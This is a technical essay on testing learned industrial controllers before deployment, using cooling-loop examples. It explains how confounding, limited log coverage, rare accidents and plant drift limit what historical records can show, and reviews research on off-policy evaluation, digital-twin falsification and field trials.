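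It is therefore important to separate the laws from the assumptions that accompany them. Energy conservation holds at any temperature. A constant heat load does not follow from it, as the equipment with the internal fans shows. Engineers can test such assumptions in several ways:

- They can fit the simulator without the 438 raised hours and then predict them. If the errors are no larger than in other hours, extrapolating a little further is more reasonable.
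- They can compare the heat that the water carries away with the electricity that the equipment uses. A persistent difference means that the simulator is missing a source of heat or a route by which heat escapes.
- They can write down a prediction for a slightly warmer setpoint, then try it on the plant with an operator watching.

Only the live test could reveal the fans, and only if it went above 26°C. The manufacturer's manual might reveal them more cheaply.

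### Checks for poor coverage

The most common check on importance weights is the effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If 30 shifts have a weight of 34 and the rest have zero, the effective sample size is 30, and if one shift has nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is close to 1. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value can be misleading. Suppose a candidate leaves the setpoint at "usual" in 99% of shifts and raises it for all six hours in the other 1%, when electricity is very expensive. In a log of 1,000 shifts, about 526 will match, all with a weight of 1.9, so the effective sample size is 526. None of them shows what happens when electricity is very expensive. If the candidate overheated the equipment in every one of those expensive shifts, its violation probability would be at least 1%, but the estimate would miss that 1%. The average weight would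 be about 0.99 instead of 1, well within the normal variation of about 0.03 for a log of this size.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests using confidence intervals and coverage checks to decide whether to deploy a controller. In this example, however, a bootstrap interval would again be misleadingly narrow, so engineers should calculate coverage separately for each important condition, such as expensive electricity, very hot weather or a pump out of service.

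Another approach measures how close the candidate's actions are to the records. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) applies it to controllers for hospital ventilators. The researchers trained a neural network on the recorded combinations of patient state and ventilator setting, then used it to score how typical each controller's choices were. They kept the most typical 10% of the controllers from each training method and picked the one that scored best on fitted Q evaluation. But they scored how typical the choices were only in states that the data contained. On the cooling loop, raising the setpoint at 24°C would score as typical, but the test would not cover 28°C, where the candidate might spend most of its time.

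A nearest-neighbour check is simpler. It measures the distance between a proposed state and action and the closest record. However, distance is hard to define. A record with the same temperatures and one more pump running may be very close numerically, but the proposed action could be dangerous without that pump.

Engineers can also train several models on the same log and compare their predictions. Disagreement between the models can signal unfamiliar conditions, but as the worm-gear tests showed, it can fall again when conditions are very unfamiliar. Feng and Guan therefore added a second measure, the spread of each model's own predictions, which kept growing as they randomised more inputs. If the spread exceeds a threshold, such as the largest value on validation data, their method gives the action an extremely low score. This works better than using disagreement alone, but neither measure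 detects an error that all the models share. For example, five models fitted to the log of the equipment with internal fans could all make the same wrong prediction of 28°C, each with a small spread.

Developers can instead restrict the candidate to what the log contains. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz do this for plant start-ups and changes between product grades, which experienced operators often handle by hand. Their method learns the region that past operations occupied. At each step, it searches for the action with the best predicted score, minus penalties for leaving that region and for changing the controls too quickly. In a reactor start-up and a paper-machine grade change, it scored better on average than the best run in the historical data. However, a large enough predicted benefit can outweigh the penalty for leaving the region. A hard limit would prevent this, but the researchers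 note that an overly strict one can block useful improvements.

Restricting individual actions can also fail to prevent an unfamiliar sequence. If developers allow any action that the existing controller chose at least 5% of the time, the candidate may raise the setpoint every hour for six hours. Each raise is in the log, but if the existing controller chose it 5% of the time, the chance of six in a row was 1 in 64 million. The restriction has to apply to the states that the candidate reaches as well as its actions.

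### Planned variation on the live plant

If the log doesn't cover what the candidate will do, engineers can deliberately vary the existing controller's choices. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller did something similar when it explored within fixed bounds. How engineers introduce the variation greatly affects how often the log includes the behavior they need. If the existing controller chose separately each hour and raised the setpoint in 20% of hours instead of 5%, a shift with six raised hours would still occur only once in 11 years. But if it chose at the start of each shift, and raised the setpoint throughout 2% of shifts, there would be about 29 such shifts a year.

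Those 29 shifts would also be trials of the candidate's behaviour, with the risks that involves. A cautious team would build up to them by trying two raised hours on a mild day, then three, and continuing only while the temperatures matched the predictions. Very rare experiments may not be worth running, because the few results get very large weights. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives a probability above which trying an action is certain to give a smaller average error than leaving it out. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows the effect of too little variation in a simulated problem, where every learning method compared got worse as the old controller's smallest action probability fell.

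Three Siemens researchers, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, built planned variation into repeated deployments in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024). In each round, they fitted a model to the log and used it to train ten controllers under safety restrictions. They rewarded nine of the controllers for behaving differently from one another and used the tenth, which had no such reward, to measure progress. They then ran all ten for 200 steps each, added the results to the log and started again.

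They tested this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator designed to reproduce common difficulties of industrial control. In one experiment, the average cost fell from 216.5 in the original log to 182.7 after four rounds with the reward for variety, and to 188.9 without it. The model's predicted costs also came closer to the true ones, which suggests that the wider log had improved the model. In another experiment, with a different safety restriction, variety made little difference to the cost and no significant difference to the model's accuracy.

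The original logs contained a lot of variation. The researchers generated the log with random actions in the more successful experiment, and added 33% randomness to a simple controller in the other. A plant that has followed one fixed rule for years would give the method much less varied data to start from. Running ten new controllers in every round is easy in a simulator but hard to justify on a reactor, where each would need its own safety argument. Operators are most likely to agree to such experiments in mild weather with every pump working, so the log would still contain very little about a hot day with a pump out of service.

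## Do the records show what an action causes?

A log can contain hundreds of records of an action and still be misleading about its effects if operators took the action for reasons nobody recorded. An operator might add cooling after hearing a pump rattle, or because a colleague mentioned that the heat exchanger was overdue for cleaning. The log contains the new setpoint and the temperatures that followed, but not the rattle or the conversation.

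*Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) describes similar unmeasured confounding in factories that can rework faulty lots of products. Staff probably rework badly damaged lots more often than nearly good ones, so reworked lots can have poor yields even if reworking helps. An analyst can correct for the damage described in the records, but the records may omit some of what the staff saw.

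Standard off-policy evaluation assumes that this doesn't happen, as Taufiq (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*.

### A hidden reason in the cooling log

Suppose the cooling loop's operators make one decision per shift, which is whether to add extra cooling by lowering the water setpoint. The heat exchanger is fouled in 20% of shifts. Operators can usually tell, and they add cooling in 90% of fouled shifts but only 10% of clean ones. Nobody records the fouling. On average, 1,000 shifts look like this:

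| Heat exchanger | Extra cooling | Shifts | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouled | Yes | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Fouled | No | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Clean | Yes | 80 | 0.8 | 1% |
| Clean | No | 720 | 14.4 | 2% |

Extra cooling at least halves the violation rate in both conditions, but an analyst with only the log can't see the first column. In the log, 14.2% of the 260 shifts with extra cooling had a violation, compared with 3.3% of the 740 shifts without it, so extra cooling appears to make violations about four times as likely.

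To find out what a rule would cause, we have to apply it to fouled and clean shifts in their true proportions:

- never adding cooling: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%
- always adding cooling: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%

The log reverses the order of the two rules. A controller trained on it would learn to save energy by never adding cooling, and its developers would expect a violation rate of 3.3% instead of 11.6%.

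Importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation would also give 3.3%, because they use the same recorded columns. The usual warnings would not appear either, because coverage is excellent (740 matching shifts) and the average importance weight is 1.

### How feedback disguises cause and effect

Automatic controllers cause a related problem. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that when a controller responds to the plant's measurements, its actions become correlated with the disturbances affecting the plant, which complicates estimating a model of the plant from the data. Engineers have studied this problem for decades as closed-loop identification.

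A simple version, ignoring delays, shows how badly this can go wrong. Let x be the water temperature and y the equipment temperature, both measured from their normal values, and let v be the effect of changes in the heat load. Warming the water by 1°C warms the equipment by 1°C:

y = x + v

The controller lowers the water temperature by 2°C for every degree that the equipment is too warm:

x = −2y

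Every record in the log then satisfies y = −x/2. A regression would give the estimate that cooling the water by 1°C *warms* the equipment by 0.5°C. The controller only cools the water when something else is heating the equipment, so the estimate reflects the controller's rule instead of the plant's response.

Now suppose the engineers add a test signal r to the setpoint, and choose it without looking at the state of the plant. The controller's rule becomes x = r − 2y, and solving the two equations gives

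x = (r − 2v) / 3 and y = (r + v) / 3

Increasing r by 1°C raises both temperatures by a third of a degree on average. Dividing the effect on y by the effect on x gives the right answer, 1, because r is unrelated to v. A plain regression of y on x would still be wrong, and would give −0.2 if r and v varied by the same amount.

Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, from a course at Linköping University, also describes a method that doesn't need a record of the test signal. It models the disturbances along with the plant, and its estimates approach the right answer as the amount of data grows, provided the data vary enough and the model can describe both. In his example with 10,000 samples, a model with too simple a description of the disturbances gave a biased result, while one with the correct description was accurate. On a real plant, nobody knows the correct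 description in advance. Methods that use a recorded test signal can work with a simpler description of the disturbances, but their estimates are usually less precise.

Good control also makes causes harder to find in the records. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) simulates plants in which a controller holds a vessel's temperature steady by moving the coolant valve. As control improves, the slow part of any disturbance shows up less in the temperature and more in the valve position. The temperature still affects product quality, but it varies so little that the effect is hard to detect. The controller can also cancel a disturbance's effect so completely that the data show no connection between the disturbance and the product.

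*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem on a Google server floor. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. A model trained on their logs could predict the air temperature by adding that offset to the water temperature, without learning anything about the effects of the fans and valves.

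The engineers therefore varied the controls at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds, they changed each fan speed and valve position by a limited random amount, within a range that historical data indicated was safe. They then ran the floor for about a day with a controller based on these three hours of data, and for about a day with one based on a week of ordinary logs, 56 times as much data. When temperatures and pressures were near their targets, the controller based on the logs cost 7% more to run. It also strayed from its targets more often.

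A third model used three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently rated best. Those data covered a wider range of actions than the ordinary logs, but the resulting controller cost 27% more to run than the one based on random changes. Conditions differed between the tests, although the controllers ranked the same in all four combinations of water temperature and server load. The comparison shows that random changes produced a more useful model, but it measured running costs, so it doesn't show whether the model could predict rare violations.

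### What a correct simulator has to predict

A simulator fitted to the log of the fouled heat exchanger could reproduce its violation rates exactly and still be wrong about both rules. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, a paper first posted in 2023, define what such a simulator gets wrong. They call a simulator interventionally correct if, for essentially every starting state x₀ and every sequence of actions a,

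distribution of simulated outcomes from x₀ under a = distribution of X(a) given x₀

X(a) is what the real plant would do if someone imposed the actions a, regardless of what the operators would have chosen. The definition requires the simulator to predict only the probabilities, not what happens on any individual shift. If the simulator meets this definition, engineers can also use it to test a controller that chooses each action in response to the measurements so far.

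Cornish and colleagues then state a theorem that is well known in causal inference but, they say, less so among people who build digital twins. If the operators sometimes did something other than a, even an infinitely long log does not determine the distribution of X(a) without further assumptions.

The proof constructs a second plant that produces the same log but responds differently to action a. In the cooling example, operators added cooling in 26% of shifts, and nobody saw what would have happened in those shifts without it. A plant where none of those shifts would have had a violation without the added cooling would produce exactly the same log as a plant where all of them would have, so no analysis of the log alone can tell the two plants apart.

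### Bounds that hold whatever the operators knew

The two imaginary plants also give the best and worst cases. Violations without extra cooling occurred in 2.44% of all shifts, which is 3.3% of the 74% in which operators added none. The violation rate under "never add cooling" is therefore between

2.44% + 26% × 0 = 2.4% and 2.44% + 26% × 1 = 28.4%

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They hold however strong the confounding is, and here they contain the true rate of 11.6%. For "always add cooling", the bounds are 3.7% and 77.7%. The two intervals overlap, so we can't even tell from the log which rule is safer.

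Cornish and colleagues use the bounds to test simulators. A simulator that gives a rate outside the bounds must be wrong. If a simulator predicted a violation rate of 1% for "never add cooling", the engineers could reject it, because the violations already in the log amount to more than that. But passing the test never proves that a simulator is correct. One that predicts 3.3% is inside the bounds, although the true rate is 11.6%.

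A real log also has random variation. Cornish and colleagues allow for it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of about four percentage points for 1,000 shifts. With 24 recorded violations, that margin is too wide to reject even a simulator that predicted none. An exact binomial calculation on the same data puts the lower bound at about 1.5%, which is enough to reject the prediction of 1%.

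The gap between the bounds, as a fraction of the possible range, is the probability that the operators did not take the actions in question. If a six-hour sequence occurs in 3% of shifts, the gap is 97% of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues reduce this problem by considering narrower groups of cases, defined partly by what happened during the sequence.

Suppose operators never add cooling in the first hour of a shift. In the second hour, they add it in 95% of the shifts where the equipment has passed 27°C and in 5% of the others. If one shift in ten passes 27°C, operators add cooling in only 14% of all shifts, so the bounds on its effect are 86 points apart, compared with 5 points for the hot shifts alone. If the recorded actions depart from the sequence being evaluated before the equipment could get hot, nobody knows whether that shift would have passed 27°C, so the calculation cautiously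 keeps the shift and assigns it the worst possible outcome.

### A test on hospital patients

The method's main demonstration is medical. Cornish and colleagues tested Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, against MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They used the first four hours of treatment for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each hour, the doctors' action was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

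The researchers used 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them. Each hypothesis concerned one measurement, such as heart rate, in one group of patients after one sequence of treatments. Half of the 1,442 hypotheses were about whether Pulse's average was too low, and half were about whether it was too high. The researchers compared the records with 26,115 simulated patients. A correction for multiple testing limited the chance of even one false rejection to 5%.

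The tests rejected Pulse's predictions for 10 of the 14 measurements. They rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of 94 about sodium. Pulse consistently gave chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low, and sodium and glucose levels that were too high. Manski's original bounds, which don't account for anything that happens after the start, rejected only one of 46 hypotheses about chloride. They rejected none about potassium, while the tests using narrower groups rejected 13.

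Comparing the simulator directly with the records would have been misleading. Cornish and colleagues show one case where the simulated and recorded averages for blood bicarbonate are close and another where they are further apart. The bounds reject the closer match in the first hour, but they do not reject the other. A match with the records is evidence that the simulator is accurate only if the treated patients resemble the patients who did not get that treatment.

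The cause of Pulse's failure is harder to identify. The researchers could set only seven starting values for each patient, and Pulse used defaults for the other ten measurements, including chloride. Some errors may therefore have come from the starting values rather than from how Pulse simulated the response to treatment. A developer would still want to know about these errors, but they are weaker evidence that the simulated physiology is wrong.

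### Are plants easier than hospitals?

An engineer could reply that a plant has far more sensors than a patient and that its physics is better understood. Cornish and colleagues accept part of this. They prove that there is no confounding if the recorded history and the actions completely determine what happens next, and say that this assumption may be reasonable in some low-level physics or engineering settings. The operator of such a plant may still act for unrecorded reasons, but knowing them would not improve a prediction based on the recorded history and the actions.

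The condition is plausible for a tank's level over the next minute, if the log includes every flow in and out. It is much less plausible for the highest temperature in a six-hour shift, which depends on the weather, production and equipment that may fail.

Fortunately, complete determinism is not necessary. It is enough that the log includes everything relevant to the outcome that influenced the decisions. On the cooling loop, an analyst who has the heat load and both temperatures can calculate how well the heat exchanger is working, because at a steady temperature

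K = Q / (T − T_water)

A fall in K reveals the fouling, so the analyst can separate fouled shifts from clean ones, recover all four violation rates in the table and obtain the correct 11.6% and 4.8%. Better instruments can solve the problem, but only if they measure the right variable. In an example from Cornish and colleagues, drivers who know that their brake pads are old avoid braking hard, so a fleet's records make hard braking look more effective than it is. Recording the age of the pads would correct for this, but not for a similar effect of the weather.

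A model can fit the log accurately even when the instruments miss a condition that affects the outcome. Suppose the instruments don't record fouling, and operators added cooling in every fouled shift and in no clean one. The equipment always reached 27°C in the fouled shifts and 25°C in the clean ones. A model that predicts 27°C with extra cooling and 25°C without it fits every record, but it also implies that extra cooling heats the equipment. Because the action indicates whether the equipment was fouled, the fit overstates how well the recorded measurements alone predict temperature.

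Confounding is less likely in logs from automatic controllers. If a program chose the setpoint and the historian stored every input the program used, the log contains every reason for the choice. Engineers would need to check that operators could not override the program, and that the stored readings are the values the program used, not hourly averages. But if the program followed a fixed rule, its log doesn't show what other setpoints would have done under the same conditions. Logs from human operators may have better coverage because operators vary their choices more, but often for reasons that the log leaves out.

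### How strong would the hidden reason have to be?

Worst-case bounds allow for operators who know everything about the coming shift, which is usually too pessimistic. Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affected the operators' choices, then calculates how wrong the estimate could be. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) expresses this limit as a number Γ. Knowing the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most Γ, where the odds are the probability that the action happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

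For "never add cooling", the ordinary estimate gives each shift without extra cooling a weight of 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35, to represent the shifts in which operators did add it. The correct weights would be 1/0.1 = 10 for the fouled shifts and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for the clean ones. Γ limits how far the correct weights can be from 1.35. The lowest and highest possible violation rates are then

2.44% × (1 + 0.35 / Γ) and 2.44% × (1 + 0.35 × Γ)

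where 0.35 is 0.26/0.74, and the second formula applies until it reaches the worst-case bound.

| Γ | Possible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2.9% to 4.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% to 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.5% to 11.0% |
| 26 | 2.5% to 24.7% |
| No limit | 2.4% to 28.4% |

The odds that operators leave the cooling alone are 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.8 overall but only 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 in fouled shifts. The true Γ is the ratio of these odds, about 26. An analyst who assumed a Γ of 5, thinking it generous, would report a maximum of 6.7%, which is below the true rate.

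An analyst can't estimate Γ from the log, because the log doesn't contain the hidden factor. As a guide, the analyst could measure how strongly a recorded factor, such as the outdoor temperature, changes the operators' odds of adding cooling. But a hidden factor may matter more than any recorded one, as fouling does here. Asking the operators why they add cooling would probably be more useful. Sensitivity analysis is still a good way to expose weak safety arguments, such as one that fails at Γ = 2, where the confounding is fairly mild.

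Repeated decisions make the problem worse. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) applies a similar limit to each decision in a sequence. With Γ = 2 at each hourly decision, the weight for a six-hour shift could be wrong by a factor of up to 2⁶ = 64. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kallus and Zhou derive the tightest possible bounds for processes that run indefinitely, assuming that the hidden factor is fixed or follows a stable pattern. Calculating these bounds exactly is a difficult optimisation problem, so they use approximations.

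### Changing the setpoint at random

Randomisation removes the need to guess Γ. If a coin toss determines whether to add cooling, fouled and clean shifts are equally likely to get it, and a simple comparison of the two groups converges on 11.6% and 4.8%, even if nobody has measured the fouling or knows about it.

The disadvantage is that the violations happen in the real plant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two rules, the engineers would need about 250 shifts under each, or four months in total. They should expect about 29 violations in the 250 shifts without extra cooling, and about 15 in the 250 under the operators' usual practice. That might be acceptable if a violation makes a cabinet slightly warm, but not if it damages a reactor.

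Engineers can learn some of what they need from much smaller changes by measuring temperatures instead of counting violations. In a planned step test, they choose a time in advance, change the setpoint by perhaps 1°C, hold it there and record how the equipment responds. Under the energy balance, the response time is proportional to C/K, so if fouling reduces K by 40%, the equipment takes about 1.7 times as long to reach its new temperature. The test needs no violations, but engineers still have to rely on the energy balance to predict what would happen near the limit.

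A single step may not contain enough information about a plant with complicated dynamics. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) studies how to design better test signals while limiting the disturbance to the plant's output. It uses a condition called persistent excitation, which a signal meets at order n if no fixed weighted sum of its last n values is always zero. A constant signal fails at order 2 because the difference between its last two values is always zero. A signal that switches randomly between two levels passes at every order. The paper proves that a signal that meets this condition at a high enough order makes it possible to identify the plant's response while the controller keeps running. The theorem covers linear models, so it may not apply if the plant behaves differently near its limits.

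Operators will need the right to refuse a test that looks dangerous, and their refusals can bring the confounding back. Suppose they add cooling in every fouled shift and follow the coin toss only in clean ones. The shifts without extra cooling would then all be clean, with a violation rate of 2%, while those with it would have a rate of 7.3%, so extra cooling would again look harmful. Comparing the shifts by the action the coin toss assigned gives 5.6% without extra cooling and 4.8% with it, which correctly shows that extra cooling reduces violations. But this difference comes entirely from clean shifts. The experiment would contain no information about a fouled exchanger without extra cooling, the condition in which half of the shifts have a violation. Engineers should therefore record every refusal and the reason for it, and keep the candidate from running the plant in those conditions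 until they have other evidence that it is safe.

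## Can past data bound rare accidents and future change?

Even a log that covers everything the candidate controller will do and records every reason for the operators' choices spans a limited period. An accident that happens once in 50 years will probably be missing from it, and the plant may later respond differently than it did when the log was recorded.

Longer records help bound the risk of rare accidents but not the effects of future change. Records from ten years ago may describe a heat exchanger and a production schedule that the plant no longer uses.

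### The rule of three

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which happens when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. A record of n hours without an accident therefore supports, at 95% confidence,

λ < 3/n

This is the rule of three. Applied to shifts instead of hours, it also gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean shifts for a claim of one violation in 1,000.

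The rule shows that a log can provide little evidence that a controller meets the targets in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a chapter for engineering students, that the standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs) and covers control functions that safety depends on continuously during normal operation. For these functions, the targets are rates of dangerous failures per hour. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, such a rate is equivalent to the rate of the hazard itself.

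| Claim | Event-free hours needed | Years on one plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one event a year | 26,000 | 3 |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour (limit for SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (limit for SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 |
| Below 10⁻⁸ per hour (limit for SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 |

Even if nothing went wrong during an 840-hour trial at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan, the trial alone is evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.0036 per hour, or one failure every 12 days.

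The requirements are also hard to meet in practice, because a controller whose true failure rate only just satisfies the claim has a 5% chance of producing the required failure-free record. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 1/28 of the claimed rate. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs 54 years of records instead of 34.

According to Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineering forum, nobody may claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The post accepts reliability analysis, industry databases or experience in a similar application as support for the claimed rate. But a database is unlikely to have an entry for a newly trained neural network.

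With independent protection, most of the controller's failures cause demands instead of accidents, so the first row of the table is the relevant one.

### When the rate is not constant

The constant-rate assumption is often wrong. If only the hottest 1% of hours are dangerous, an accident-free year contains about 88 of them. The upper bound on the risk per hot hour is then about 3.4% (3/88), a hundred times the bound for an average hour. If next summer has twice as many hot hours, the total risk doubles.

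Past data give a weaker bound when the accident rate is rising. If the rate is constant, five years without an accident support a bound of 0.6 accidents a year. But if wear doubles the rate every year, the same record only bounds the expected number of accidents in the coming year at about 3.1. A longer record would hardly help, because with annual doubling, about as many accidents are expected in the coming year as in all the past years combined.

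Software failures don't fit the assumption well either. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were suitable for safety, partly because a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it. Similarly, a learned controller with fixed parameters makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same inputs, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

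### Reaching rarer events in simulation

Even if simulating a shift takes only one second, plain random simulation is slow for very rare events. Suppose the cooling loop exceeds its limit only when a pump fails (one shift in 1,000) during a surge in heat load (one shift in 100). If the two are independent, they coincide in one shift in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within about 10% would take about a year of computing.

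Importance sampling can do it in 17 minutes. The engineers simulate 1,000 shifts and make each fault occur in half of them, so about 250 shifts have both. They then give each of those 250 a weight of

(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 1/25,000

which brings the estimate back to one in 100,000. The arithmetic is the same as for reweighting a log, except that the engineers choose how often each fault occurs and can make sure that the simulated shifts cover the dangerous combinations.

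On a complicated plant, nobody knows beforehand which combinations of disturbances are dangerous. The cross-entropy method searches for them by running a batch of simulations, keeping the runs that came closest to a violation, and adjusting the sampling so that disturbances like the ones in those runs become more common in the next batch. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the method to systems that make decisions in sequence, as a controller does. The main risk is that the search can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another, which would make the estimated probability of a violation too low.

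Splitting is useful when the plant approaches its limit gradually. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated shifts reach 26°C. Engineers start 1,000 new runs from those states with new random disturbances, and 50 reach 28°C. They start another 1,000 from the 28°C states, and 20 reach 30°C. The estimated probability that a shift reaches 30°C is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000, from only 3,000 runs. Splitting helps much less when a failure takes the temperature from normal to dangerous in one step.

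Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the controller fail. A designer can then fix the weakness. But the method produces examples of failures rather than the probability of failure, and a search that finds no failures does not show that none exist.

All the estimates depend on the assumed frequency of faults. If pumps fail in one of every 50 heat surges because surges strain them, the true probability in the cooling example is one in 5,000, 20 times the estimate.

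Small errors in the simulator also matter more for extreme events. Suppose the simulator draws the highest temperature in each shift from a normal distribution with a mean of 24°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The temperature then exceeds 30°C in about one shift in 32,000. If the true standard deviation is 1.8°C, the probability is about 14 times higher, although most shifts would look much the same.

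Engineers can vary uncertain numbers in the simulator, such as the heat-transfer coefficient K, to see how much its predictions change. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about these numbers from doubt about whether the equations are right. Varying K will not reveal a fan or a chemical reaction that the equations leave out.

### Near misses and extrapolation

Near misses are much more common than accidents, but counting them does not tighten the bound on the accident rate. Suppose the equipment exceeds 28°C 20 times in a year and never reaches the 30°C limit. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 20 near misses become violations. At 20 near misses a year, the upper bound is about three violations a year, the same as the rule gives for a year without violations when near misses are not counted.

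Near misses therefore tighten the bound only if the engineers have a separate estimate of the proportion that become violations. Records from the existing controller might provide one, but the proportion can change with a new controller. A candidate that normally runs at 28°C will produce constant near misses, most of them harmless, while another might stay at 24°C until a misread sensor leads it to stop the cooling.

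Extreme-value theory extrapolates from the largest measurements instead of counting them. For many kinds of data, the amount y by which a measurement exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly large values become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the excess has a maximum.

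Suppose the temperature passes 27°C in 50 shifts a year, by 0.5°C on average. The frequency of passing 30°C then depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | σ | Shifts above 30°C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.6°C | never |
| 0 | 0.5°C | one every 8 years |
| 0.2 | 0.4°C | one every 2 years |

With 50 measurements, the 95% margin on ξ is nearly ±0.3, so a year's data can't distinguish between these cases. Even an exact value of ξ would help only if temperatures of 30°C had the same causes as temperatures of 27°C, because measurements from 50 warm afternoons contain no information about other causes, such as a burst pipe.

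### How a plant changes after the log ends

Some changes are gradual, such as fouling in a heat exchanger, wear in a pump, or a catalyst's loss of activity. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a learning program keeps updating the controller's model to allow for the catalyst's decline. Other changes are sudden. A technician replaces a sensor with one that reads 1°C lower, or a supplier delivers feedstock with a different composition. Maintenance can also change how a plant responds, even when it improves the equipment.

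The controller can cause changes too. Operators who see it usually cope with warm afternoons may wait longer to step in. The owner may use the energy savings to run more equipment. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, point out that all 28 control studies they classified treated the computing workload as independent of the controller's efficiency. They are concerned that the extra work offsets the energy savings, but it also produces extra heat, possibly more than the log ever recorded.

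Evidence on how learned controllers perform under real conditions is limited. Ullah and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found that 18 tested their methods only in simulation and five had results from real infrastructure. They cite one field study of buildings in which performance degraded as conditions changed, and another study in which simplified assumptions about occupants inflated simulated results. But they did not measure either effect themselves, and one person classified the papers from their abstracts.

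### A month in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test in much more detail. In early 2025, the researchers ran a learned controller for a month in a house in Indiana, where it chose a heat pump's thermostat setpoint every hour. They trained it on records from November 2023, and it updated its model of the house every day.

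Most of the model's parameters were still changing when the month ended, and some had become implausible. The sunlight parameter had fallen below zero, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. The penalty for using the heat pump had dropped to zero, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

They suspect that a mismatch between the model and the equipment was part of the problem. The controller planned how much power to use, but the thermostat accepted only a temperature. The model relied on a sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat had its own sensor elsewhere and often switched the heating off early. The controller also made no deliberate test changes, so its new data contained little information about how the house responded.

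The controller still used about 21% less energy than a constant setpoint, so monitoring energy use would not have revealed the faulty model. Some of the saving came from keeping the house colder, and correcting for indoor temperature reduced it to about 8%. The occupants reported discomfort three times.

Communication and measurement failures interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues left the affected days out of their energy comparison. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring savings, but those days are the most important ones for a safety case. They also warn that if a command fails to reach the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, the controller learns from an action that never happened. They recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the record.

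The test covered one house and one learning method, and the software blocked any setpoint below 17°C. The test also doesn't show that the house changed, because the way the controller learned could explain the drift. But a controller that changes after approval is as much of a problem for a safety case as a plant that changes.

There is also evidence that a simulator doesn't always need to be very accurate. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports that controllers trained on building models with deliberately wrong thermal properties still managed temperature effectively. This is encouraging for ordinary temperature control, where feedback corrects many errors, but it is much weaker evidence about rare faults, when there may be no time for feedback to work.

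### Testing on later records

Developers often test a model on records chosen at random from the whole log. This hides gradual change, because the training and test records come from the same months. Suppose fouling warms the equipment by 0.2°C a month under otherwise identical conditions. A model fitted to a random selection of the year's hours will have an average error near zero on the remaining hours. If the developers instead fit it to the first nine months and test it on the last three, its predictions will average about 1.2°C too low.

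The later test is much closer to the conditions the controller will operate in, but it covers only the kinds of change that occurred in those three months. The house controller's developers checked it on a later period, the second half of December 2023, but they also used that period to choose settings, and they deployed the controller more than a year later.

### Detecting drift during operation

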